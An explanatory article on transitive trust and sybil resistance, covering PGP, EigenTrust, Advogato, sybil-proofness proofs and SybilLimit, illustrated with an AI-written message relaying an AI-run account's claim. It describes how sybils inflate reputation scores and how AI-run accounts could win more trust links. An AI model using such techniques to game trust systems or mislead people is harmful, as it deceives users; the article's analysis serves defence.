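# Can trust passed along social connections vouch for AI-generated or AI-relayed content?

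## What it takes for trust to pass from one person to the next

Transitive trust is trust in a stranger that rests on a chain of trusted intermediaries. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Alice trusts Carol somewhat too. People reason this way whenever they act on a friend's recommendation. Software designers have used the same reasoning in computer systems since the early 1990s, first to decide which encryption keys to accept and later to score accounts, websites and traders. This reasoning is harder to justify now that AI agents write and pass on much of what people read. These agents are programs built on language models that post, make payments or delegate tasks with little supervision.

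Suppose Nadia gets a message from her friend Ruth saying that the hall at the town library is free on Saturday, the library has approved the booking, and Nadia should pay the £200 deposit today. Ruth's AI assistant wrote the message by summarising a post from an account called Hall Finder, and an AI agent writes and sends all of that account's posts. Nadia has known Ruth for ten years but has never heard of Hall Finder.

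A trust graph is a network of accounts in which a link means that one account trusts, befriends, pays or vouches for another. In this one, a link runs from Nadia to Ruth and another from Ruth to Hall Finder, which Ruth follows. Nadia's trust in Ruth is direct because it comes from her own experience. Any trust Nadia has in Hall Finder is transitive because it would come through Ruth. Hall Finder is an AI-run account, meaning that an AI agent produces and sends its posts and replies. Ruth's account is AI-assisted, meaning that a person runs it and posts text or media that AI wholly or partly produced. Ruth and her assistant have both relayed the claim, meaning that they passed on something that came from someone else, whether they copied, summarised or reworded it.

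A vouch is a public statement by one account that others should trust a second account for some purpose. Ruth's message works as an informal, private one, but it is unclear what she has vouched for. There are at least six questions she might be taken to answer:

1. Is the account a distinct person, and not one of several names under the same control?
2. Is the account who it says it is?
3. Is its holder honest and competent?
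4. Did its holder write the item?
5. Is the item true?
6. May the sender ask for the action?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Someone with only one account can still use another person's name. A correctly named account can belong to someone who is dishonest or has poor judgment. Ruth is honest and sensible, but she did not write the message. Even if she had written it after checking the library's website, the website might have been out of date. And even if the hall is available, that does not give Hall Finder the authority to tell Nadia to spend money.

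The answers also differ for Hall Finder, which is not a person but may be the service it claims to be, and its report may be right. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, describes a similar case, in which one AI service tells another that the resources for an event are available and that a brief about it has approval for release. Boots treats identity, evidence, factual correctness and permission as separate matters. In one example, a service is honest about being registered but misleads its listener into thinking that any registered service may approve a release. The question about honesty and competence also covers two separate things. Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, describes a finance officer whose honesty is beyond doubt but who drinks at lunch, so his employer trusts him not to falsify the accounts but doesn't trust his numbers to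 be right.

These six questions are the test for each of the nine cases below, which range from the early trust algorithms to signed records of who delegated what to which agent.

### What a PGP signature vouches for

PGP, the email encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, separates two of these questions. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and a secret key, which she needs to read it. The name on a public key can be false. If Charlie makes a key, attaches Alice's name to it and posts it on a bulletin board, people will send Alice messages that Charlie can read. The remedy in the 1994 *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* is an introducer. David, who knows which key is Alice's, signs it with his own, and anyone who already has David's key and trusts his signatures can then accept hers.

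David's signature on Alice's key means only that the key belongs to her. Zimmermann points out that a user could sign a sociopath's key without risking any credibility, so long as the key really was the sociopath's. PGP therefore needs two separate facts about every key: whether it belongs to the person named on it, and whether that person is careful when signing other people's keys. The program can calculate ownership from the signatures on the key, but the user has to tell it how far she trusts the owner's judgement.

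GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, calls these two facts validity and owner trust. GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* explains that the user rates each owner's judgement as unknown, none, marginal or full. By default, the program accepts a key if the user has signed it herself, or if one fully trusted owner or three marginally trusted owners have signed it with valid keys. The path of signatures back to her own key must have no more than five steps. In the manual's example, Alice has signed Blake's key, so she knows it is his. She may still think he is careless about checking keys, in which case his signatures on Chloe's and Dharma's keys don't help validate those keys for her.

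In *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, Finney explains that somebody the user knows, personally or by reputation, must have signed a key before the user can treat it as valid. Many users wrongly believe that any path of signatures between two people is enough. Validity can pass through several steps of a chain, but owner trust cannot, because the user has to rate each signer on the path. PGP therefore requires much less transitive trust than the phrase "web of trust" suggests. It also shows only whether a key belongs to the person named on it.

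### When a recommendation carries trust

The user's guide illustrates its caution with a friend who does not lie but is gullible enough to trust the President not to lie. Trusting the friend is no reason to trust the President, because the friend is a bad judge of honesty in others.

Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, generalizes this into a rule that trust can pass down a chain only when the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. Functional trust is trust that someone can do a thing, such as repair a car. Referral trust is trust that someone can recommend a person who does it. Suppose Bob is Alice's regular babysitter, and Eric is the mechanic Bob uses for his own car. Alice learns nothing from this about Eric as a babysitter, and little about him as a mechanic, since she has never had reason to think Bob knows about mechanics. The purpose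 of the last link must also fall within the purpose of every earlier link. Someone with a good record of recommending mechanics can therefore recommend a person to change a wheel, but a good record of recommending wheel-changers would not qualify him to recommend a mechanic.

Jøsang also wants referrals to rest on first-hand experience. Otherwise Alice may count Bob and Claire as two opinions of a mechanic when Bob is only repeating what Claire told him. For the same reason, Bob should pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered rather than blend it into his own view. Ruth's assistant blended its sources into a summary, which can easily obscure who saw the library's calendar and who only read about it.

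Some arithmetic makes these conditions clearer. Suppose Alice puts a 0.9 probability on Bob being right about who knows mechanics, Bob puts 0.9 on Claire being right about which mechanics are good, and Claire puts 0.9 on Eric being a good mechanic. If the three judgements succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

Eric might turn out to be good by luck even if one link fails, so 0.729 measures only the support that the chain itself provides. That support shrinks quickly as the chain gets longer, and seven links at 0.9 give only 0.478. *Trust transitivity in social networks* studies a simple model of this kind on large random networks and finds that trust can spread across the whole network only if some fraction of the links carry absolute trust.

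Now suppose that Claire is a good friend of Bob's but is right about mechanics only half the time. Bob gave her 0.9 because she is kind, keeps her promises and would never mislead him. With 0.5 on the middle link instead, the chain is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The original calculation mistook a measure of friendship for a measure of Claire's skill at judging mechanics. This mistake is easy to make with trust graphs, because a link that records "Bob follows Claire" usually doesn't specify what he trusts her for. Jøsang concedes that practical systems may have to drop the distinction between referral and functional trust, since the information needed to draw it is often missing. The designers of trust algorithms such as EigenTrust and Advogato had to decide how to interpret such links.

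Independence matters most when Alice asks for a second opinion. If two independent chains are each sound with probability 0.729, the chance that both are unsound is 0.271 × 0.271, or about 0.073, so the chance that at least one is sound is about 0.927. But if the second friend got her opinion from Bob, the probability stays at 0.729, no matter how many more of Bob's friends Alice hears from. The same problem arises when AI agents repeat one another's reports.

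Transitive trust is justified when each intermediary judges others reliably for the purpose at hand and does not share its errors with the other links the conclusion depends on. Some writers deny that trust is transitive at all. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to any account of trust on which Bob can add to the list of things Alice trusts without her consent or even her knowledge. On such an account, if Bob decided to trust Rob, Alice would then trust Rob too, even if she already believed he was a thief.

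Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, tries to prove that trust is transitive in order to show what goes wrong. He treats trust as a rule of inference. If Alice trusts Bob on some matter and believes that Bob has said something about it, she believes what he said. Bob's honesty justifies the step from "Bob says it" to "Bob believes it", and his competence justifies the step from "Bob believes it" to Alice believing it herself. Now suppose Carol, whom Bob trusts, tells Alice something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe it if he knew what Carol had said, and that since Bob is competent, she should believe it too. This argument never uses Bob's honesty, so it would work just as well if Bob were a liar, which means something in it must be wrong.

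The step that fails is Alice's guess about what Bob would believe. In Christianson's counterexample, adapted from the 1997 paper, Carol holds a backup of Bob's cryptographic key and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She gives Alice a message for Bob containing what looks like the key. Under an arrangement Alice doesn't know about, the message means that Carol has destroyed the key. Bob has not betrayed Alice's trust, because he has told her nothing. Alice's mistake was to assume that the message would mean the same to him as it did to her.

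Christianson suggests, as one repair, that Alice rely only on what Bob tells her. This brings him close to Jøsang, who assumes from the start that Bob has actually recommended Eric to Alice. They disagree less than the title of the 1997 paper implies, because Christianson and Harbison rule out trust that passes silently, but their argument allows an explicit vouch for a stated purpose. Ruth's decision to follow Hall Finder was not such a vouch, because she made it for her own reasons and told Nadia nothing about them.

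An explicit vouch can mislead even when everyone is honest. Christianson imagines Bob recommending Carol's garage to Alice because he has always had excellent service there. But Carol treats Bob well because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets a worse deal than his experience led her to expect. Alice can avoid much of this problem if she can check the work. Christianson separates trust from reliance, in which one person depends on another but may be able to verify what the other has done. Nadia relies on Ruth for the news about the hall, but she can also ring the library to check it.

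### One party behind many accounts

All of this assumes that Bob, Claire and Eric are different people. In a sybil attack, one party poses as many by using multiple identities, called sybils, to gain influence that one participant should not have. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asks how a computer on a network can tell from messages alone that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the computer can test the identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

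The test must be something one party cannot do twice at once, such as solving a difficult computational puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can take them one after another and create an unlimited number of identities.

Vouching does not get around this. If the rule is to accept any newcomer vouched for by q accepted identities, attackers who together hold q accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even one attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each separate group of q honest participants and solves each group's puzzles in turn, and every group vouches in good faith. With 1,000 honest participants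 and q set at 10, that yields 100 identities.

According to Douceur, a system without a central authority could escape these results only if all participants had nearly equal resources, the whole system tested everyone simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of faulty participants anywhere in the system. He argues that no large system can meet these conditions, so under realistic assumptions nobody can rule out easily created false identities without a central authority. The PGP web of trust, his example of an apparent solution, fails because false identities can get in at the start and undermine the chain of vouchers built on them.

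A central authority doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says Douceur proved that only trusted certification could eliminate sybil attacks entirely, but notes that he gives no method for ensuring each party gets exactly one certificate. The authority still has to establish who each person is, perhaps by meeting them or checking their documents.

Douceur's participants start out as strangers, but people on a social platform often already know one another, and trust graphs exploit that. An attacker can create ten thousand accounts and have them vouch for one another, but getting honest people to trust them takes more work. An attack edge is a trust link from an honest account to an account the attacker controls. If Hall Finder is one of ten thousand sybils and Ruth is the only honest person who follows any of them, the attacker has a single attack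 edge. An algorithm that limits how much trust can cross that edge also limits the harm, however many accounts lie behind it.

If an honest company runs Hall Finder, Ruth's link to it is not an attack edge, and a perfect sybil defence would let the false report through. Boots makes the related point that several genuine publishers copying the same source are not, for that reason alone, a sybil attack. If the operator is an attacker, the protection depends on attack edges staying scarce. That was a reasonable assumption when winning a stranger's trust took a person's time. An AI-run account can hold many friendly conversations at once, and only experiments can show how often people come to trust such accounts.

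## EigenTrust and Advogato: computing trust from links

EigenTrust and Advogato are early algorithms that limit how much trust can cross an attack edge. Both start from trust seeds, which are accounts that the system's operators assume to be trustworthy, and work outward along the links. EigenTrust divides a fixed amount of trust among all the accounts, while Advogato accepts some accounts and rejects the rest.

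### EigenTrust

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) tried to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks that anyone could join anonymously. They rated accounts rather than files because an attacker can produce unlimited fake files. They assumed that an account that supplies good files will probably rate other accounts honestly. In Jøsang's terms, they inferred referral trust from functional trust.

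The calculation begins with each account's own experience. Account i's local score for account j is the number of satisfactory dealings minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

Suppose Nadia, Ruth, a neighbour called Omar and Hall Finder rate one another's tips about local events. Nadia's local scores are 3 for Ruth and 1 for Omar. Ruth gives Nadia and Hall Finder 2 each. Omar gives Ruth 2 and Hall Finder −2, because Hall Finder has given him one good tip and three bad ones. Hall Finder gives its only positive score to Ruth.

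If these numbers went straight into the calculation, an attacker could give its friends a score of a million. EigenTrust therefore turns each account's scores into shares that add up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

Nadia now gives 0.75 of her trust to Ruth and 0.25 to Omar. Ruth splits hers equally between Nadia and Hall Finder, while Omar and Hall Finder each give all of theirs to Ruth. An account that has given no positive scores passes its trust to the seeds.

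Trust then moves through the network in rounds. In each round, every account passes on what it holds according to its shares, except for a fraction a, which returns to the seeds:

t_new = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p

Here t lists the trust each account holds, C is the table of shares c_ij, and p describes how the returning trust is divided among the seeds. The superscript T swaps the table's rows and columns, so that each account adds up the trust it receives rather than the trust it gives. Suppose a is 0.2 and Nadia is the only seed, so she starts with all the trust. After one round Nadia has 0.2, Ruth 0.6 and Omar 0.2. After two rounds Nadia has 0.44, Ruth 0.28, Omar 0.04 and Hall Finder 0.24. The scores settle at 0.362 for Nadia, 0.404 for Ruth, 0.072 for Omar and 0.162 for Hall Finder. Ruth finishes above the seed, which is common. Kamvar and colleagues found in simulations that seeds have above-average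 scores but rarely the highest. In their network of 1,000 accounts, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

The final scores also describe a random walk. Suppose someone moves from account to account, following each link with a probability equal to its share and jumping back to a seed one time in five. Each account's score is the share of time they would spend there, which is 40.4% for Ruth's. PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed for ranking web pages, works the same way.

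Now Hall Finder's operator creates two sybils that rate each other, and at first nobody else rates them. In the version without a seed, a is zero and all six accounts start with equal trust. The sybils start with a third of the total and keep it by passing it back and forth. With 96 such sybils, the operator would hold 96% of the trust. When Nadia is the seed, the sybils get no trust, because all of it starts with her and none reaches them.

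The operator then has Hall Finder stop rating Ruth and give its whole share to one of the sybils. Without a seed, trust keeps flowing through Hall Finder to the pair of sybils and never comes out, until the honest accounts have none left. With a seed, a fifth of the sybils' trust goes back to Nadia in each round.

| Account | Isolated sybils, no seed | Isolated sybils, Nadia as seed | Hall Finder rates a sybil, no seed | Hall Finder rates a sybil, Nadia as seed |
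|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.157 | 0.362 | 0 | 0.287 |
| Ruth | 0.314 | 0.404 | 0 | 0.218 |
| Omar | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Hall Finder | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0 | 0.087 |
| The two sybils together | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0.349 |

Even with the seed, the operator's three accounts hold 0.437 between them, up from the 0.162 that Hall Finder used to hold alone. Adding more sybils would split this total among more accounts without raising it, because all of the trust has to enter through Ruth's link, which carries 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.218, or about 0.087, per round. Since a fifth of the operator's holding leaves each round, the total levels off at 0.087 / 0.2 = 0.437. The operator could have reached that level with one sybil.

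*A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) proves a general version of this limit for PageRank with seeds, and the limit also applies to EigenTrust. As long as no seed belongs to the attacker, the attacker's accounts can hold at most (1/a − 1) times the trust that the honest accounts linking to them held before the attack, which is four times when a is 0.2. The limit is useless in a network of four accounts, where four times Ruth's score is more than 1. In a large network where the honest accounts linking to the attacker held 0.1% of the trust, it restricts the attacker to 0.4%.

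Even with a limit on the total, an attacker can raise one account's score. If Hall Finder and its sybils rate one another, so that trust keeps returning to Hall Finder, its own score rises from 0.162 to 0.243. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, tested this attack in a simulated marketplace. One sybil raised the attacker's score measurably, and fifty sybils more than doubled it. Kamvar and colleagues had reported that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when 70% of the accounts conspired against it. Traupman calls their evaluation flawed, but the two simulations measured different things, and a network can have fewer bad downloads overall while an attacker in it still profits from sybils.

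The choice of seeds matters a great deal. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no seed must belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few seeds, such as the network's designers. In Traupman's simulation, sybils created by a corrupt seed scored on average nine times as high as those created by an ordinary attacker.

EigenTrust also turns Omar's −2 for Hall Finder into zero, as if he had never dealt with it. In *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) looked for ways to keep bad experiences like his, using 800,000 trust ratings among 130,000 people on Epinions, a product review site. They compared three ways of handling distrust. The first ignored it. The second let trust pass along chains of any length but distrust only one step, so Omar's warning would reach Nadia, but the opinions of anyone he distrusted would be ignored. The third treated distrust as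 negative trust and passed both along together, with the odd result that two distrusts in a row multiply into trust.

The researchers compared these methods by hiding some of the known ratings and trying to predict them from the rest. Even a little information about distrust improved the predictions noticeably. But this only tests whether an algorithm can predict whom people will trust. If many people on the site trusted a plausible fraud, the most accurate algorithm would predict that others would do the same.

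### Advogato and maximum flow

Raph Levien launched Advogato, a website for free-software developers, in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used these certifications to calculate who could post articles. The calculation grew out of *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (1998), in which Levien and Aiken worked out the best resistance to attack that a trust calculation could offer and designed one that achieved it.

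Their method uses maximum flow, which is the most that can travel from one point in a network to another when each link has a limited capacity. If a link that can carry 5 units leads into one that can carry 3, the maximum flow along that route is 3. In a larger network, we can find the bottleneck by looking at cuts. A cut divides the network into two parts, with the source in one and the destination in the other. Everything that reaches the destination must cross between them, so the flow cannot exceed the total capacity of the links that cross from the source's part to the destination's. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest such total among all possible cuts.

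Advogato gives each account a capacity that shrinks with its distance from the seed. According to Ruderman, the site used 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 for accounts three steps away, and smaller numbers beyond that. Flow calculations limit links rather than accounts, so Advogato splits each account into an entrance and an exit. An account with capacity c has a link of capacity c − 1 from its entrance to its exit and a link of capacity 1 from its entrance to a destination shared by all accounts, called the sink. Each certification becomes a link of unlimited capacity from the certifier's exit to the certified account's entrance.

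The program then sends as much flow as it can from the seed to the sink. It accepts every account that delivers its one unit to the sink, so the total flow equals the number of accepted accounts. It always tries the shortest available route first, which ensures that every account that passes flow to others is also accepted. Advogato ran the calculation once for each of its three levels and gave each member the highest level at which the program accepted them.

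A small example shows how this limits sybils. Suppose Nadia is the seed, with a capacity of 20, and accounts one step away have a capacity of 6 and accounts two steps away have 3. Nadia certifies Ruth and Omar. Ruth certifies Hall Finder, which certifies ten thousand sybils. Ruth delivers one unit to the sink and can pass on up to 5. Hall Finder delivers one unit and can pass on up to 2, so only two sybils get in. The operator could do better by persuading Ruth to certify the sybils directly, but at most five of its accounts would get in, including Hall Finder.

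Ruderman, following Levien and Aiken, proves the general bound by cutting the network in two, with the honest accounts on one side and the attacker's accounts and the sink on the other. The flow across the cut equals the number of accepted accounts. For each honest account accepted, one unit goes straight from that account to the sink. The rest of the flow, one unit for each of the attacker's accounts accepted, can cross only from honest accounts that have certified one of the attacker's. Ruderman calls these honest accounts confused. A confused account with capacity c can send at most c − 1 units to the attacker's accounts, so the number of bad accounts accepted is at most the sum of c − 1 over all the confused accounts. This bound doesn't depend on the number of sybils. On the real site, one confused account two steps from the seed could let in at most 199 bad accounts.

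The common sink makes this work. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, shows that methods which judge each account separately are much weaker. An attacker can find the accepted account with the fewest certifiers and get those same certifiers to vouch for one of the attacker's own accounts. The method cannot tell the two accounts apart, so it accepts both, and the attacker can repeat this with any number of accounts. In Advogato, the accounts compete for the same flow. The disadvantage is that adding a certification somewhere in the network can push out a previously accepted account.

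Ruderman found that an attacker can weaken the protection by bringing the accounts it has deceived closer to the seed, which raises their capacity. Suppose it has deceived one account with capacity 400 and 400 distant accounts with capacity 1 each. The formula allows 399 bad accounts. The attacker then gets the account with capacity 400 to certify one of the attacker's own accounts, which certifies the 400 distant ones. Their capacities rise to 25 each, and the formula now allows 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999 bad accounts.

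In *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a blog post about this attack, Ruderman says the attacker's gain is proportional to the square of its cost. Matt Brubeck replied that the argument depends on a particular interpretation of the attack model. The attacker may also fall well short of 9,999, because the account it uses to link to the distant ones has a capacity of only 100, so most of the flow would have to reach them by other routes.

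Levien thought Advogato worked well in practice. After about 18 months the site had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling, which he called strong anecdotal evidence. He also said that the method can limit the number of hostile accounts but can't keep out any particular one. For example, someone registered as "rms", claiming to be Richard Stallman, the leader of the free software movement, and 288 members certified the account as a Master. One of them was fairly sure it was fake but felt that the real Stallman deserved the recognition. Advogato ranked the account as a Master, which was still within the method's limit because it was only one account.

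### Copying the whole graph

Other algorithms need a seed too. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric score can resist sybils. As Traupman explains, a score is symmetric if renaming the accounts doesn't change it. Such a score depends only on the pattern of links. A follower count is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without a seed.

The proof starts with any network in which some account ranks above the attacker's. Such a network must exist unless the score gives every account the same number, which would make it useless. The attacker creates a sybil for each account in the network, including its own, and links the sybils to one another exactly as the originals are linked. The network now consists of two identical halves with no connection between them. Swapping every account with its copy would leave the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric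 score must give each copy the same number as its original. The attacker therefore controls an account that ties with the one that used to outrank it, without gaining any new trust from honest accounts.

In the example, Hall Finder's operator would create fake copies of Nadia, Omar and Ruth. Without a seed, the fake Ruth would get exactly the same trust score as the real one.

If Nadia computes the scores from her own position, the copying fails. Swapping the two halves would move the starting point from Nadia to her copy, so the halves are no longer interchangeable. Since no link leads from the real half to the false one, the copies get no trust. Fixed seeds have the same effect. Traupman describes EigenTrust as symmetric because every user sees the same scores, but this applies the definition loosely, since exchanging a seed with an ordinary account would change the result.

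A trust score needs a viewpoint or a seed to resist sybils, but having one isn't enough. Hall Finder raised its own score from 0.162 to 0.243 even with Nadia as the seed. A score can resist sybils in value, in rank, or in both. It resists them in value if adding sybils cannot give any of the attacker's accounts a higher score than the attacker had before. It resists them in rank if adding sybils cannot move any of the attacker's accounts up to or past an account that used to score higher than the attacker.

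Suppose Nadia scores each account by the maximum flow from her to it. This score resists sybils in value. Any flow that reaches one of an operator's accounts must cross the links that honest accounts made to that operator's accounts, and creating more accounts doesn't add to those links.

Sybils can still improve their operator's rank, though. Suppose 5 units of trust can flow from Nadia to Hall Finder. A rival, Room Guide, gets 3 units directly from Nadia and 4 more through a link from Hall Finder, so it scores 7. Hall Finder's operator creates a sybil with no trust to pass on and makes the link to Room Guide come from the sybil instead. Room Guide drops to 3, below Hall Finder's unchanged 5. Withdrawing the link would have changed the scores in the same way, but with the sybil the operator can still appear to recommend its rival.

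Seuken, Tang and Parkes (2010), in *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems*, make a similar distinction for false reports. They require that a lie neither raise the liar's score nor lower anyone else's, and note that meeting both requirements protects the ranking. Maximum flow meets only the first requirement against sybils. The Room Guide example shows that it does not protect rank, contrary to a passing remark by Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, that it resists sybils in both senses.

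### When every sybil can make a claim

Resistance in value also doesn't limit how many sybils can get a good score. If Nadia calculates the maximum flow to each account separately, every sybil behind Hall Finder can have a score of 5, because each calculation reuses the same links. This is a serious problem if each account with a score of 5 can ask her for something, but not much of one if she only wants to know which account to believe.

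Members of file-sharing networks who upload files for others expect to download some in return. Seuken and colleagues call a system that tracks this an accounting mechanism. It has to add up contributions, not average opinions as a reputation system does, and any report that Bob did work for Alice counts in his favour and against her. Sybils are also more useful to an attacker here. A website owner who creates fake pages to promote a real one doesn't care how the fake pages score, but in a file-sharing network an attacker can use each sybil with a positive score to download files until the score runs out, then discard the sybil.

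Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, set out to show that this is unavoidable. They assumed that an accounting mechanism has four reasonable properties:

- Accounts with no recorded work do not affect anyone else's score.
- Names do not matter, so that from any one member's position, two accounts with the same links get the same score.
- A single good report from a known account can raise the score of a stranger.
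- Nobody can gain by lying about work.

The requirement about names is weaker than Cheng and Friedman's symmetry condition because it keeps the viewer fixed. It therefore also applies to scores computed from one person's position, which the copying argument does not cover.

Their proof compares an honest newcomer with a sybil. Suppose Jack has done 10 units of work for Iris. A stranger, Kit, does some work for Jack, who reports it truthfully. Kit's score rises, and Iris does some work for Kit. Now Jack creates a sybil and falsely reports that it did the same work. Iris can't tell the sybil from Kit, so it must get the same score and the same service. Seuken and Parkes called this a strongly beneficial attack because Jack gained something for no work. They also used this term for attacks in which the ratio of work received to work done grows without limit, and called an attack weakly beneficial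 if the ratio stays bounded.

Stannat and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, found a mistake in this argument. Iris would have had no reason to believe Jack's report if he hadn't done 10 units of work for her. That work is an attack edge, and they count it as part of the work the attack requires. An attack with one sybil that receives 1 unit has then required 10, so it is weakly beneficial at best and the proof doesn't establish its claim. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

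The impossibility result holds again if we also assume that adding a second sybil next to the first does not lower the first one's score. Jack's work stays at 10 units however many sybils he creates. If each receives 1 unit, ten sybils get back what he put in and a thousand get back a hundred times as much. Stannat and colleagues prove a similar result for sybils arranged in a chain. They point out that several published mechanisms have these properties, including BarterCast, a maximum-flow method designed for file sharing.

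They also work out what would prevent it. The main condition is that all the accounts Jack vouches for must share the score that one of them would have had alone. The total along a chain of sybils must also stay finite, trust must pass only along real paths, and no account's score may exceed what those paths can carry. Under these conditions, the sybils' combined score can't grow without limit relative to what the attacker earned honestly. Extending this result from scores to actual work also requires assuming that the scores are a good guide to how much work the accounts will receive. The sharing condition puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because if Jack introduces ten real friends, they have to share the trust that one would have received alone.

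Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already found a similar trade-off in a different way. Under their definition of strong transitive trust, a fixed amount of work by one member is enough to get service for any number of newcomers that member introduces. Any mechanism with this property is open to strongly beneficial attacks. The Delft objection does not refute this result, because the introducer's work stays fixed while the number of newcomers grows. They also present a mechanism with a weaker form of transitive trust that prevents strongly beneficial attacks, but prove that even this weaker form allows weakly beneficial ones.

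Later work has mostly tried to limit the gain from sybils rather than eliminate it. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) shows that maximum flow and two kinds of personal random walk all let a group of sybils gain in total, even though each score is calculated from one member's position. It proposes making trust decay as it spreads through the network. In a test on more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation that its members run collectively, this kept the attacker's gain within a chosen limit however many sybils there were. Making scores fade over time, as some other systems do, made the problem worse.

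### AI-run and AI-assisted accounts

None of these proofs depends on whether a person or a program runs an account. An operator could use AI to give ten thousand sybils their own faces, writing styles and years of plausible posts. Advogato would still accept no more of them than it would of ten thousand blank accounts, as long as they won no more certifications from honest members.

AI affects that condition. If AI-run accounts persuaded fifty well-placed members to certify one of them, where only one would have done so before, Advogato's formula would still hold, but its limit would rise from 199 bad accounts to 9,950. SybilLimit, which uses random walks through a friendship network, depends on the number of attack edges in much the same way, as do flow scores based on payments between AI agents. The results on accounting have a similar weakness, because they measure an attacker's effort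 in units of work. When an agent can do that work for a few pence, an attack classed as only weakly beneficial may still be well worth the money.

None of these results applies to a single account. If Hall Finder has one account and gives Ruth useful tips, it earns its score of 0.162 fairly, whether a librarian or an AI agent writes them. The score gives Nadia some evidence that the account is honest and competent, assuming people rated it for those qualities, but it leaves the other five questions open. The "rms" account, for example, had 288 certifications but did not belong to Stallman.

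Ruth is a harder case because she earned her score, the highest in the example, through dealings in which she wrote her own messages. When her assistant starts writing them, they go out with the same score. Kamvar and colleagues had good reason to rate accounts rather than files, but their approach works best when an account's next file resembles its previous ones. If Nadia pays the £200 and then finds that the hall was never free, she can record one bad dealing with Ruth. This lowers her local score for Ruth from 3 to 2, and Ruth's share of her trust from 0.75 to 0.67.

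## SybilLimit: bounding fake accounts by counting friendships

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) are protocols that use only the pattern of friendships to limit how many sybils each member of a network accepts. As in Advogato, the limit depends on the number of attack edges. But each member starts from their own position, so nobody has to choose a seed or hold a map of the whole network.

In *SybilLimit* (2008), Yu, Gibbons and colleagues assume that every link represents a real relationship that both sides agreed to, which keeps attack edges scarce. If there are many sybils and few attack edges, removing those edges would split a large part of the network from the rest. They argue that honest social networks rarely contain such a narrow cut.

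A narrow cut also slows a random walk that starts at Nadia's account and follows friendships. After enough steps, the starting point makes almost no difference, and the last step is equally likely to have crossed any friendship in the network, in either direction. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time. A network is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a network of a million members needs about twice as many steps as a network of a thousand. If the honest network is fast mixing, a short walk from Nadia can reach any part of it but will probably not cross one of the few attack edges.

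### Random routes

SybilGuard uses a kind of walk called a random route. Each member creates a fixed, random table that pairs every incoming link with its own outgoing link. If Ruth's table pairs the link from Nadia with the link to Omar, every route that reaches Ruth from Nadia goes on to Omar. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on.

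Nadia accepts a newcomer if the newcomer's route meets hers. Two honest members' routes will probably meet if they are long enough, for the same reason that a group of 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday. In a synthetic network of a million members, long enough meant 1,906 steps.

If there is one attack edge, a sybil's route has to cross it to meet Nadia's route among the honest members. All routes that cross it follow the same path afterwards and can differ only in how many steps they have left, so there are fewer than 1,906 of them. Each can register only one account, so the attacker gets at most about 1,900 sybils accepted per attack edge, however many it creates.

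At that rate, about 500 attack edges would let in as many sybils as there are honest members. Long routes are also more likely to cross an attack edge. With 15,000 attack edges, more than half of these routes do, and SybilGuard no longer limits the number of sybils accepted.

SybilLimit replaces the one long route with thousands of short ones, each about 10 steps. Members use a new set of tables for each round of routes, and only the last link of each route, called its tail, counts toward accepting a newcomer. The newcomer registers at the tails of its own routes, and Nadia accepts it only if one of those tails matches one of hers.

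To see how this limits sybils, let r be the number of routes each member sends out, w their length, m the number of friendships among honest members and g the number of attack edges. In each round, one attack edge lets the attacker register at no more than w tails among the honest members, which makes r × g × w over all the rounds. Each of Nadia's r tails is equally likely to be any of the 2m links, counting each friendship once in each direction. On average, the number of matches is therefore at most

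r × (r × g × w) / 2m.

SybilLimit sets r in proportion to the square root of m, which is enough for two honest members to find a match with high probability. This makes r²/2m a constant, so the number of matches grows only in proportion to g × w. In a fast-mixing network, w grows with log n, where n is the number of honest members. This gives the bound of O(log n) sybils per attack edge, which means at most a constant times log n.

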